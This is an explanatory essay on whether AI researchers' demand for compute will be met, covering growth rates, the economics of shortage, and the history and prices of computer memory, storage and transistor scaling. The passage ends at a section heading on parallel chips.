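# Growth in computing power and storage, and whether AI researchers will get the compute they want

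## What does it mean to say that researchers' demand for compute will be met?

Compute is computation treated as a resource, which AI researchers buy, rent, apply for and queue for. Since the first programmable computers of the late 1940s, memory, storage and processing speed have each grown by many factors of ten. Some forecasters conclude from this history that AI researchers will get the compute they need.

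Computing power and storage have grown for decades, but whether this means researchers will "get the compute they need" depends on what that phrase means. The growth is good evidence that a fixed amount of computation becomes cheap. It is much weaker evidence that total supply will keep up with total demand, or that a particular researcher will get what a particular project requires.

### Units

A bit is the smallest piece of information in a computer, a 0 or a 1. Eight bits make a byte, which is enough for one letter of English text. A gigabyte is a billion bytes. Working memory is the fast memory that holds what a processor is using at the moment. It holds unsaved changes to an open document, so a power cut can destroy them. Storage is slower and cheaper, but it keeps its contents without power, so the photos on a phone survive a flat battery.

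An instruction is one step that a processor carries out, such as fetching a number or comparing two numbers. Older comparisons of computers use MIPS, millions of instructions per second. AI work is mostly arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts, and is measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is one such operation, for example multiplying 1.5 kilos of apples by a price of $3.20 a kilo.

FLOP/s is the number of those operations a machine does each second. FLOP relates to FLOP/s as litres relate to litres per minute. Someone who does one multiplication every ten seconds on a pocket calculator works at 0.1 FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) lists a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips at 720 million billion FLOP/s when calculating with four-bit numbers, which are very short. The person with the calculator would need about three billion years to do what one of those chips does in a second.

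Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model. An email provider trains a spam filter on millions of old messages, then uses inference to sort new ones. Both use compute, and they compete for the same chips.

### Growth rates

If a quantity starts at N0 and multiplies by g every year, then after t years it has reached

N(t) = N0 × g^t

It has doubled when g^t = 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the doubling time, ln 2 / ln g.

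Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the world's total computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. By the formula, that capacity doubles every 0.693 / 1.194 = 0.58 years, or about seven months. Epoch AI separately estimates that the capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Those additions double every 0.693 / 0.916 = 0.76 years, or about nine months. The difference between the two rates compounds quickly. Over four years, growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies a quantity by about 119, while growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies it by about 39.

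The two estimates are compatible because one describes the total stock of chips and the other describes the flow of new ones. If additions kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, growth in the total would gradually fall towards that rate.

Dividing the yearly growth factor of demand by that of supply shows whether supply is keeping up. If demand quadruples each year while supply triples, the ratio of demand to supply grows by a factor of 4/3 each year. After three years, that ratio has more than doubled, even though supply has grown 27-fold.

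### Three readings of the claim

"Researchers will get the compute they need" can mean:

- (a) Affordability: a fixed amount of compute becomes cheap enough, in time, for researchers to buy.
- (b) Keeping pace: the total supply of compute grows as fast as the total demand for it.
- (c) Access: a given researcher can get what a given project needs.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. A small country has one data centre with two customers, a company and a researcher named Ana. Ana has a fixed grant of $10,000 a year. The data centre triples its capacity every year. The company's demand for compute quadruples every year, and so does the size of experiment that researchers in Ana's field consider worth publishing.

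| | Year 0 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one unit of compute | $1,000 | $500 |
| Units the data centre can supply | 100 | 2,700 |
| Units the company wants and can pay for | 90 | 5,760 |
| Units Ana's project needs | 10 | 640 |
| Units Ana gets | 10 | 20 |

In year 3 the data centre sets aside 20 units for open sale and gives the company the other 2,680. Compute is affordable, since Ana's old ten-unit project now costs half as much and the grant would pay for it twice. Supply does not keep pace with demand, since the company alone would buy more than double what the data centre can supply. Access falls far short, since Ana has about 3% of what the current project needs.

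The growth rates in the example are close to real ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year through 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The example's price is artificial because it falls on a fixed schedule, whereas real prices respond to demand.

Falling costs can also be a reason why supply fails to keep pace. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, told Goldman (2026), in *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs*, that demand often surges when something becomes more efficient, because people find new uses for it. Economists know this as the Jevons paradox. (GPUs, graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI work.)

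### Demand, need and shortage

In ordinary speech Ana demands 640 units, but economists use the word more narrowly. OpenStax's *Supply and Demand*, a textbook chapter, defines demand as the amount consumers are willing and able to buy at each price, so someone who cannot pay has no effective demand. At $500 a unit Ana can pay for 20 units and gets 20, so by this definition the data centre has met her demand in full. A forecast that "demand will be met" could come true in that sense while most researchers went without.

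Demand is therefore a schedule of quantities, one for every price, and a forecast that gives a single number for it has left something out. Blank and Stigler (1957), in *Demand and Supply*, made this point about engineers, whom many Americans then believed to be in short supply. They found people using the word "shortage" in three senses:

- The actual number falls below some social goal, such as having more engineers than a hostile power.
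- Buyers want more than sellers offer at the going price.
- Supply grows more slowly than demand at recent prices, so the price rises.

Blank and Stigler looked at salaries instead of a social goal, since nobody agreed on one. Relative to the earnings of all employees, engineers' pay was about a third lower in the early 1950s than in 1929. The claimed shortage of engineers, however people defined it, had not produced a long-run rise in their relative pay.

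The access reading is mostly about shortage in the social-goal sense. It requires a standard for what a project "needs", which the market does not provide. Suppose the data centre raises its price to $1,250 and the company cuts its order to 2,692 units. Orders now match capacity exactly, so by the textbook definition nobody's demand is unmet, even though Ana's grant buys only eight units, which is less compute than she had in year 0.

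If rising prices cure an excess of demand, it may seem odd that a shortage could last for years. Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, showed how it can. Call the shortage X, the amount buyers want minus the amount sellers offer at today's price p. Sellers raise the price faster when the shortage is larger:

dp/dt = kX

Each extra dollar on the price closes m units of the gap, partly by discouraging buyers and partly by drawing out supply. Demand meanwhile drifts upward by e units a year, so

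dX/dt = e − mkX

If the shortage starts at zero, it grows until the two terms on the right cancel, and then it stays at e/(mk) while the price rises by e/m every year. With e = 100, m = 2 and k = 0.5, the shortage settles at 100 units and the price rises $50 a year. If sellers react ten times as fast, the shortage settles at 10 units, but the price still rises $50 a year. Arrow proved this result not only for one market but for many linked markets whose goods are substitutes. He assumed that demand rises by a fixed amount each year, whereas demand for compute grows exponentially, which in the same equation makes the shortage keep growing instead of levelling off.

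Some sellers keep prices too low to end a shortage even when they could raise them. Conversable Economist's *Increasing Your Supply of Shortages* (2013) summarizes six everyday kinds of shortage collected by the economist Robert Goldfarb. One is concert tickets, which performers often sell for less than the market would bear because fans resent high prices. AI companies have rationed too. Epoch AI noted that by May 2026 Anthropic had cut customers' quotas at peak hours and was rewarding use at quieter times. Companies often allocate compute internally without setting a price. Catanzaro told Goldman that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, turns down requests for chips by saying, "I'm sorry, Bryan, but those are sold."

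Unmet demand for compute can take the form of queues, quotas, higher prices, or projects that researchers shrink, drop or never start. Abandoned projects may matter most for research, but unlike prices and queues, they mostly leave no public record.

### What would count as evidence

The measure of affordability is the price of a fixed computation over many years, including memory and rent as well as the chip's list price. The long-run record is favourable. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia's H100 of 2022 cost about six times as much as its P100 of 2016 but does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. This comparison somewhat overstates the usual rate of improvement. A seventeenfold gain in six years means doubling about every eighteen months, whereas Epoch AI puts the average doubling time across chip generations at about two and a half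 years.

A sustained rise in the cost of the same work would count against affordability. One bad year, such as the chip and memory shortage of 2026, would not settle it, since the claim says only "in time". But without a date, no evidence could refute the claim. A testable version would specify an amount, a budget and a year, as the roboticist Hans Moravec did when he forecast cheap machines with the computing power of a human brain by the 2020s. At $500 a unit, Ana's 640-unit project costs 32 times the grant, so the price must halve five more times before she can afford it. That would take twelve and a half years at the average pace, and the field will have moved on by then.

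If supply were keeping pace with demand, rents would be steady or falling, delivery times would be short and some chips would stand idle. In 2026 there were many signs that it was not. Epoch AI reported in May that hourly GPU rents had risen about 30% that year. In September, *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reported that Nvidia had indicated its production of chips and systems could fall roughly $100 billion short of customers' needs the following year. The rents are better evidence than Nvidia's figure, because a supplier has reasons to advertise strong demand for its product, and customers who expect rationing have reasons to ask for more than they will use.

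Growth in usage is harder to interpret. Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, was growing roughly tenfold a year at current prices, while the world's capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. The tenfold figure comes largely from tokens that Google and other providers had already processed, so there were chips available to serve that demand. Blank and Stigler had the same difficulty with engineers, because in a free market the number employed in a given year is both the number demanded and the number supplied, and it cannot by itself reveal a gap between the two. Token counts can grow faster than hardware capacity for a while if providers switch to smaller or more efficient models, and Epoch AI, which calls its estimates highly uncertain, did not know what mix of models produced the totals. I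 would put little weight on the ratio of ten to 3.4 as a measure of shortage, though it does suggest that demand is growing faster than supply.

Access is the hardest of the three to check, because the obvious data cover only research that went ahead. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, reviewed papers from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. They found that accepted papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, used a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46, pulled up by a few very large projects. Only about one paper in six stated a number. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time. Researchers may have used four because that was enough, or because they cut their projects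 to fit what they had, and GPU counts from published papers can't show which.

How often researchers change or drop projects for lack of compute is a closer measure of whether their demand is met. For *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States in 2022 and asked how often, over the previous two years, they had rejected, revised or abandoned a project for lack of compute, data or available researchers. About 76% had revised projects at least "sometimes" for lack of compute, which suggests that their demand was not fully met. But 43% had never rejected a project for that reason, and respondents rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers.

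The questions are still good, but the answers predate ChatGPT and the rush for chips that followed it. The survey also sampled people who had published in leading AI venues or held AI jobs in industry, so it probably missed most people who had already left the field for lack of compute.

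## How much have computer memory and storage grown since the first programmable machines?

The Manchester Baby, an experimental computer that ran its first program in June 1948, had 128 bytes of working memory. A 32-gigabyte set of memory modules for a desktop computer in 2026 holds about 270 million times as much. For most of that time, the price of a gigabyte of working memory fell tenfold about every five years. After 2010 it fell roughly tenfold in 14 years, and disk and flash prices also fell more slowly.

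The Baby is the usual starting point because it was the first electronic computer to run a program stored in its own memory. On earlier electronic machines, changing the program meant resetting switches and cables.

### Working memory: tubes, cores and chips

In 1946 computer designers had fast electronic circuits but no memory that could keep up with them. Freddie Williams, a British radar engineer, tried to make one from a cathode-ray tube, the kind used as a screen in radar sets and old televisions. By late 1947 he and his colleague Tom Kilburn had kept 2,048 bits on a tube for hours, and they built a computer, the Manchester Baby, to test whether such a memory would work inside one. Its main memory was a single tube, which could hold 1,024 bits according to the Centre for Computing History's *The Manchester Baby, the world's first stored program computer*.

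The University of Manchester's *The Williams Tube* explains that the tube stored a bit as the charge on a spot of its screen. An electron beam hitting the spot knocked out more electrons than it delivered, leaving the spot positively charged. The machine stored a 0 by drawing a dot and a 1 by stretching the dot into a dash. Electrons knocked loose along the dash fell back onto the original spot and cancelled its charge. The machine read the bit by hitting the spot with the beam again. The spot charged up again only if it had stored a 1, and a metal plate in front of the screen picked up the resulting pulse.

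The charge leaked away within tenths of a second, so the machine had to keep reading every spot and writing it back. The Baby refreshed two of its 32 lines during each 1.2-millisecond instruction, so refreshing the whole memory took about 19 milliseconds.

The main alternative to the Williams tube was the mercury delay line, which sent bits as sound pulses through a column of mercury. A computer with a delay line had to wait for the right pulse to come round, whereas the beam in a Williams tube could go straight to any line on the screen. The Williams tube was also cheap and compact for its time, but it was unreliable. Passing trams and motorcycles could disturb it, so engineers enclosed it in a metal box. The Whirlwind computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used more elaborate storage tubes, which cost $1,500 each, according to a page at the University of Amsterdam.

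Whirlwind's engineers replaced those tubes with magnetic cores in August 1953. A core is a small ring of magnetic material threaded with wires. A pulse of current magnetizes the ring in one direction for a 1 and in the other for a 0, and the ring stays magnetized when the power goes off. Jay Forrester, who led the work at MIT, found a way to control a single core without giving each one its own wires. The cores sat on a grid, one at each crossing of a row wire and a column wire. The machine sent half the current needed to flip a core down one row and half down one column, so only the core at the crossing got enough to flip. Whirlwind's first plane was 32 by 32, so 64 wires could select any of its 1,024 cores. To read a core, the machine pushed it towards 0 and checked for the pulse that a flip produces. A pulse meant the core had held a 1, so the machine wrote the 1 back.

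Core was faster and more reliable than the tubes, and it was the standard working memory for nearly twenty years. But workers, mostly women, had to thread the wires by hand under microscopes, and according to the Computer History Museum's *Magnetic Core Memory*, early cores cost about $1 a bit. The museum's milestone page *1953* reports that the price fell to about one cent a bit by the 1970s, after manufacturers made the cores smaller and moved assembly to Asia.

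Core memory still needed a separate ring for every bit. Chipmakers print their circuits photographically, so they make all the bits on a chip at once, and a finer pattern fits more bits for little extra work. Intel's 1103, which went on sale in 1970, was the first chip to compete seriously with core memory. It held 1,024 bits, as many as the Baby's tube or Whirlwind's first core plane. Tezzaron, a chip company, says the first DRAM chip of this size cost $10, which agrees with the one cent a bit given in the Computer History Museum's *1970*.

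A DRAM cell stores its bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor, charged for one value and empty for the other. The charge leaks, as it did on the Williams tube, so the memory has to refresh itself continually, which is why engineers call it "dynamic". Designers accepted the extra circuitry because the cells were so small. The earliest DRAMs needed four to six transistors to reach each capacitor, the 1103 needed three, and in 1976 the chipmaker Mostek needed only one, according to the Computer History Museum. At launch the 1103 cost about the same per bit as core. But chips with 4,096 bits arrived by 1973 and chips with 65,536 before the end of the decade, an increase that core could not match.

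### Storage: disks and flash

In the 1950s, working memory was too expensive to hold all of a company's records. IBM's first commercial core memory, the Model 737 of 1954, held 4,096 words of 36 bits, about 18 kilobytes, and rented for $6,100 a month. Its first hard disk, the Model 350 of 1956, held 5 million six-bit characters, or 3.75 megabytes, and rented for $750 a month, according to the Computer History Museum's *1956*. Per byte, the core memory cost about 1,650 times as much to rent, but it was far faster. Early cores responded in about five millionths of a second, while the disk took more than half a second on average to find a record.

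The Model 350, part of a system called RAMAC, was a cabinet six feet wide with fifty spinning metal disks, each two feet across and coated in magnetic material. An arm moved a small electromagnet, called the head, to the right place on the right disk. The head wrote a bit by magnetizing a patch of the coating in one of two directions, and read it by sensing the patch's magnetic field as it passed underneath. The patches stay magnetized without power, so a disk can keep data for years.

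Much of the later progress came from bringing the head closer to the disk. A magnetic field spreads out with distance, so a head must be very close to small neighbouring patches to tell them apart. RAMAC's head floated 800 millionths of an inch above the surface. By 1973 IBM had cut the gap to 18 millionths, Mearian writes in *CW@50*, a history for Computerworld magazine's fiftieth anniversary. Disks meanwhile shrank enough to fit in a desktop computer. Seagate's first disk for small machines held 5 megabytes in 1980, and Hitachi announced the first one-terabyte disk in 2007, according to the Computer History Museum's *Timeline of Computer History*.

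Flash memory, which Fujio Masuoka invented at Toshiba in 1984, stores data on chips with no moving parts. Each cell is a transistor with a tiny pocket of material sealed in insulation. A high voltage forces electrons through the insulation into the pocket, where they stay even when the power is off. The trapped electrons make the transistor harder to switch on, so the chip reads the bit by testing how much voltage it takes to switch on. Forcing electrons through the insulation slowly damages it, so a cell wears out after a limited number of writes, though reading does much less harm.

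Flash began as an expensive alternative to the disk. SunDisk, later SanDisk, sold a 20-megabyte solid-state drive for $1,000 around 1991, for use in a laptop. The first USB flash drives came in 2000. The Computer History Museum's *2000* credits a Singapore company, Trek 2000, with an 8-megabyte model called the ThumbDrive, and Maleval's *History 2000* (2022) lists a related American product with 16 to 128 megabytes, starting at $70. The 8-megabyte drive held only as much as five or six floppy disks, but it was faster and sturdier and fitted on a key ring.

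Manufacturers have increased the capacity of flash in three ways. They made the cells smaller, until electrons began leaking from one cell to the next. They also stored more than one bit in each cell by distinguishing finer levels of charge. Two bits need four levels and three bits need eight, so each extra bit leaves less margin for error. Mearian dates two-bit cells to 1997 and three-bit cells to 2008. When making the cells smaller no longer helped, manufacturers stacked them in layers. By 2017 they had reached 64 layers, and Samsung was shipping a 15-terabyte solid-state drive. In July 2025 the Japanese company Kioxia announced a drive of about 246 terabytes, some 65 million times the capacity of RAMAC's disk unit.

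The table compares some of these devices, with their prices at the time. The 2002 flash drive is the DiskOnKey, described in Route Fifty's *DiskOnKey turns on USB storage* (2002). The last price comes from Tom's Hardware (2026).

| Device | Year | Kind | Capacity | Price | Price per megabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whirlwind core plane | 1953 | Working memory | 128 bytes | about $1 a bit | $8 million |
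| IBM 737 core memory | 1954 | Working memory | 18 KB | $6,100 a month | $331,000 a month |
| IBM 350 disk (RAMAC) | 1956 | Storage | 3.75 MB | $750 a month | $200 a month |
| Intel 1103 DRAM chip | 1970 | Working memory | 128 bytes | $10 | $80,000 |
| Shugart ST-412 disk | 1981 | Storage | 10 MB | $1,500 | $150 |
| SunDisk solid-state drive | 1991 | Storage | 20 MB | $1,000 | $50 |
| DiskOnKey USB flash drive | 2002 | Storage | 128 MB | $150 | $1.17 |
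| Seagate 3.5-inch disk | 2017 | Storage | 10 TB | $370 | $0.000037 |
| DDR5 DRAM modules | 2026 | Working memory | 32 GB | $379 | $0.012 |

The 2026 memory cost about 300 times as much per megabyte as the 2017 disk, so memory is still much more expensive than storage.

### Why denser means cheaper

Areal density is the number of bits per square inch of a recording surface. For a disk, it is the number of bits per inch of track multiplied by the number of tracks per inch of radius. RAMAC had 100 bits per inch and 20 tracks per inch, or 2,000 bits per square inch. The IBM 3330 of 1971 had 4,040 bits per inch and 192 tracks per inch, or about 780,000 bits per square inch.

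Higher density lowers the cost per bit because a drive needs much the same motor, heads, platters and casing however many bits it holds. If engineers double the density, the price per bit falls by about half. The same is roughly true of chips, since the cost of processing a slice of silicon depends more on its area and the number of steps than on how many bits it holds. Stacked flash complicates this a little, because each layer adds steps.

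The history of disk storage fits this explanation well. *The Storage Engine* (Laws, 2015) reports that density rose from 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956 to one trillion in 2014, a factor of 500 million. Over the same period, the price of a gigabyte fell from $10 million to less than five cents, a factor of at least 200 million. So the increase in density alone could account for the fall in price.

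The 1956 price is less certain than the densities because IBM leased the machine. Mearian puts the price at $2 million a gigabyte, a fifth of Laws's figure. The disk unit would have been worth $7,500, or ten months' rent, at Mearian's price and $37,500, or fifty months' rent, at Laws's. Laws's figure seems more plausible, since IBM is unlikely to have valued the machine at less than a year's rent.

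A 500-million-fold rise over 58 years is 41% a year, or a doubling every two years, but the growth was uneven. According to the Computer History Museum's *2014*, density grew about 50% a year until 1971, then about 25% a year for two decades as the original technology matured. Growth sped up to 60% a year when manufacturers adopted magnetoresistive heads, which can detect much weaker bits because their electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field. The 60% rate did not last until 2014. Growing from the density that the first two rates imply for 1991 to a trillion bits per square inch in 2014 requires an average of only about 52% a year.

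Each method of recording eventually runs into a physical limit. On a disk, the magnetic grains that make up a bit become so small that ordinary heat can flip them. In the mid-2000s manufacturers got around this for a time by standing the magnetized regions upright in the coating instead of laying them flat, which let them fit as much as ten times the data. Overlapping the tracks like roof shingles added about 25% to capacity in 2013, and filling drives with helium, which causes less drag than air, added about 50% the next year. Engineers have also developed heads that briefly heat the coating, which lets them write on materials that hold their magnetization more firmly. According to the museum's page, this and other new methods could reach ten trillion bits per square inch, ten times the 2014 level.

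### From the Baby to a flash drive

Writers sometimes measure progress by comparing the first computer with a gadget that readers own, such as a USB flash drive. The Baby had 128 bytes, or 2^7. A drive of 8 megabytes has 2^23 bytes. The growth factor is

2^23 / 2^7 = 2^16

so capacity doubled 16 times in the 52 years from 1948 to 2000, or once every 3.3 years. In 2013 Kingston brought out a USB drive that held a terabyte, which is about 2^40 bytes. Measured to that drive, capacity doubled 33 times in 65 years, or once every two years.

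More than half of those 33 doublings would have to fall in the last 13 years, when the capacity of USB drives doubled about every nine months. Computing as a whole did not change that dramatically. The first comparison ends with the 8-megabyte drive, which was the first of its kind and small even for its day. A year earlier, IBM had released a one-inch hard disk that held 340 megabytes. The second comparison ends with the terabyte drive, which was at the top of its range in 2013, when flash was a mature, mass-market technology.

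Other starting and finishing points give other answers:

| From | To | Doublings | Years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby, 128 bytes, 1948 | First USB drives, 8 MB, 2000 | 16 | 52 | 3.3 years |
| Baby, 128 bytes, 1948 | USB drive, 1 TB, 2013 | 33 | 65 | 2.0 years |
| First USB drives, 8 MB, 2000 | USB drive, 1 TB, 2013 | 17 | 13 | 9 months |
| RAMAC disk, 3.75 MB, 1956 | First USB drives, 8 MB, 2000 | 1.1 | 44 | 40 years |
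| RAMAC disk, 3.75 MB, 1956 | Hitachi disk, 1 TB, 2007 | 18 | 51 | 2.8 years |
| Baby, 128 bytes, 1948 | Desktop memory, 32 GB, 2026 | 28 | 78 | 2.8 years |

The 40-year doubling time in the RAMAC row is arithmetically correct but useless, because it compares a one-ton machine with a device small enough to hang on a key ring.

The Baby's tube was working memory, while a USB drive is storage. Storage has always been much cheaper per byte, so comparing the two adds that price gap to the apparent growth. In the mid-1950s, the gap in IBM's rental prices was a factor of about 1,650, or nearly eleven doublings. Subtracting eleven from the 33 doublings leaves 22 in 65 years, or one every three years, close to the 2.8 years in each of the two like-for-like comparisons.

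Even like-for-like comparisons of capacity can be wrong. Google's *You’ve come a long way, Baby* says the average computer has "multiples of gigabytes" of memory, more than a billion times the Baby's. But the Baby had 128 bytes, and a billion times that is 128 gigabytes, far more than an average computer has. Capacity also depends on how much the buyer spends, so the price of a fixed amount of memory is a better measure for judging whether researchers can afford what they need.

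### Price per gigabyte

John McCallum, a retired computer science professor, spent years collecting advertised prices of memory and disks. Researchers have relied heavily on his lists, which begin in 1957 for memory and 1956 for disks. Our World in Data's *Historical price of memory* (2024), for example, uses his prices up to 2023. The memory list follows the price of working memory through several technologies, although people often call it a record of DRAM prices. Its early entries are for magnetic core and transistor circuits, as DRAM chips did not exist before the late 1960s.

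Stanford's *Memory Prices*, which David Shim compiles, continues McCallum's work. From mid-2024 it adds monthly prices for the cheapest new consumer memory and disks on Amazon. Its flash prices go back only to 2010, with four approximate values before 2016, because nobody collected flash prices as McCallum did for memory and disks.

Both collections record the lowest advertised price, which is consistent over time but is not what large buyers pay. Tezzaron estimated that manufacturers sold 75 to 80 percent of DRAM by contract. American consumer prices also rose about ninefold between 1957 and 2018, so a series not adjusted for inflation understates the real fall in memory prices by about the same factor. This is small compared with the total fall, which is about a trillionfold.

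The price per gigabyte of working memory has fallen by an average of 36% a year since 1957, but the rate after 2010 was 15%, both in constant dollars. At the first rate, the price drops tenfold in about five years, and at the second it takes about 14. Both rates come from *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, an analysis of McCallum's data by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts found a similar rate in figures from Objective Analysis, a market research firm, where prices fell 12% a year after 2010. AI Impacts could not rule out that the two sets of prices shared sources, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

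| | Period | Average fall per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 1957–2018 | 36% | 5 years |
| Working memory | 2010–2018 | 15% | 14 years |
| Hard disks | 1956–2015 | 28% | 7 years |
| Hard disks | 1985–2015 | 39% | 4.6 years |
| Hard disks | 2000–2016 | 28% | 7 years |
| Flash | 2000–2016 | 48% | 3.5 years |
| Flash | 2010–2017 | 18% | 12 years |

The best explanation for the slower fall in DRAM prices is that manufacturers have found it harder to fit more bits on a chip. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the capacity of a single DRAM chip used to grow fourfold in three to six years, but that fourfold growth from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014 will take more than ten. If a chip costs about the same to make whatever its capacity, fourfold growth in ten years means that the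 price per bit falls 13% a year. That is close to the 12% and 15% in the price data, so the slowdown in density is large enough to explain the slowdown in prices without any change in competition or demand. At the old pace of fourfold growth in three years, the price per bit would fall 37% a year, which matches the long-run average.

DRAM is hard to shrink because the capacitor in each cell has to hold enough charge for the chip to detect after some has leaked away. As cells get narrower, manufacturers have to make the capacitors taller to hold the same charge, and tall, thin capacitors are difficult to make reliably. Flash cells are easier to stack because they don't need a large capacitor. Ma and Patterson of Google write that flash capacity still doubles every three years.

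The fall in flash prices has slowed as well. The average annual fall of 48% in the table, which Mearian took from an analyst at the research firm IDC, would make flash about 35,000 times cheaper over 16 years. But Mearian also puts a gigabyte of flash at $1 in 2010 and 26 cents at the time of the article, a fall of only about 18% a year. These are round retail prices and may not be measured the same way as IDC's average, so the exact rate is doubtful. Even so, most of the fall must have come before 2010, when flash was a young technology and sales of phones and cameras were growing quickly.

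Disks have the longest record and the most confusing figures. Mearian writes that disk prices have dropped 41% a year since 1956, but this seems to confuse the growth in density with the fall in price. If density grows 41% a year, each bit takes up 1/1.41 of the space it did the year before, and its price falls by 29%. Laws's price for 1956 and AI Impacts' figure of three cents a gigabyte for 2015 give a similar decline of 28% a year.

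AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* reports that storage prices fell tenfold every 4.6 years, both from 1985 to 2015 and from 1955 to 2015, but a different error affects the sixty-year rate. The thirty-year rate comes from hard disks. The sixty-year rate implies thirteen tenfold falls, so a gigabyte that cost three cents in 2015 would have cost $300 billion in 1955, about 30,000 times Laws's price for RAMAC. The chart behind the sixty-year rate covers storage "in various formats", and its earliest points are probably working memory. If so, it compares working memory with storage, the same mistake as comparing the Baby with a flash drive.

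AI Impacts also found that disk prices barely fell between 2011 and 2015. Floods in Thailand closed several drive factories in late 2011, which may explain part of this, but AI Impacts saw signs of a longer flattening. People in the industry had expected prices to fall much faster. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, records a 2009 projection that a 40-terabyte disk would cost about $40 in 2020 if progress continued at 40% a year. That is a tenth of a cent per gigabyte, and the cheapest disks of 2015 still cost thirty times as much.

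For working memory, the slower pace continued after the years AI Impacts studied. Ma and Patterson found that the price per gigabyte of DDR4, a standard type of DRAM, fell 46% between 2022 and 2025, or about 19% a year. The price of HBM, the stacked memory in AI processors, rose between 2023 and 2025.

The difference between the two rates matters to anyone planning research years ahead. At the long-run rate, memory that costs $1,000 today would cost about $11 in ten years. At the rate since 2010, it would cost about $200. Both rates are averages over many years, and a buyer could not have used either to predict prices in August 2026, when TechSpot reported that memory prices had climbed back to 2007 levels.

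## How fast has processing power grown, and has memory kept pace?

The computation available at a given cost rose about a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. For AI chips, it has doubled about every two and a half years since the early 2010s. Memory on those chips has grown more slowly, and a leading AI machine can now do more than a thousand operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Since 2022, chipmakers have largely stopped the gap from widening by adding more of a kind of memory that has become more expensive.

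### Smaller transistors

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and a modern processor has billions of them. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. It began as an argument about cost. In 1965, the chipmaker Fairchild was about to release a chip with roughly 64 components, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. That year, Fairchild's Gordon Moore suggested in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that the most economical chip might have 65,000 components by 1975, which would require a doubling every year. In 1975, Moore revised the rate to a doubling every two years.

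Putting more components on a chip spreads its manufacturing cost over more of them. It also makes a fault more likely, and one fault can ruin the chip. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some intermediate number of components, and Moore expected that number to keep rising as manufacturing improved.

Moore's law covers how many transistors fit on a chip, but not how fast they switch or how hot they get. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how both change as transistors shrink. They divided all of a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by a factor κ, and multiplied the concentration of impurities in the silicon by κ. This keeps the electric fields inside the transistor at the same strength, so it behaves like the original on a smaller scale. To test this, they built transistors of two sizes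 that differed by a factor of five (κ = 5). When they rescaled the small transistor's voltages and currents by five, its measurements closely matched those of the large one.

Each time a transistor switches, it uses energy roughly proportional to its capacitance C (how much charge it takes to change the voltage) times the square of the voltage V. If n transistors each switch f times a second, the power they use is proportional to

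P = n × f × C × V²

Suppose κ = 2. Four transistors fit where one did, and each has half the capacitance and can switch twice as fast. The table shows the effect on a chip of fixed area, first with the voltage halved, as Dennard and colleagues proposed, and then with the voltage unchanged.

| | Voltage halves | Voltage unchanged, clock doubles | Voltage unchanged, clock unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
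| Transistors | 4× | 4× | 4× |
| Switches per second, each | 2× | 2× | 1× |
| Energy per switch | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Total switches per second | 8× | 8× | 4× |
| Total power | 1× | 4× | 2× |

With the voltage halved, the chip does eight times the work on the same power. Dennard and colleagues wrote that "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged". Chipmakers did not follow the scaling rules exactly, but for about thirty years they could expect smaller transistors to be faster and cheaper without overheating the chip.

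That ended because chipmakers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current. Below the voltage at which the transistor turns on, called the threshold, the current falls exponentially, at a rate that depends on temperature and hardly at all on the transistor's size. Dennard and colleagues had recognised in 1974 that this behaviour would not scale. At room temperature, cutting the current tenfold takes a drop of at least 0.06 volts. Their small transistor had a threshold of about 0.4 volts, so halving it to 0.2 volts would multiply the leakage by about 2,000. A chip with a few thousand transistors might tolerate that, but a chip with hundreds of millions would waste much of its power on transistors that are switched off.

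Chipmakers reached two limits, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). They had difficulty getting the voltage below about one volt, and the insulating layer that controls the transistor leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick. In 2007 the clock speeds of CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, stopped rising. Dennard himself, with Cai and Kumar, had already projected the effects of shrinking transistors further at a constant supply voltage in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (2006).

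Moore's law lasted longer, though it slowed too. By 2018 chips had about a fifteenth of the transistors that Moore's two-year doubling implied.

### Why designers turned to parallel chips

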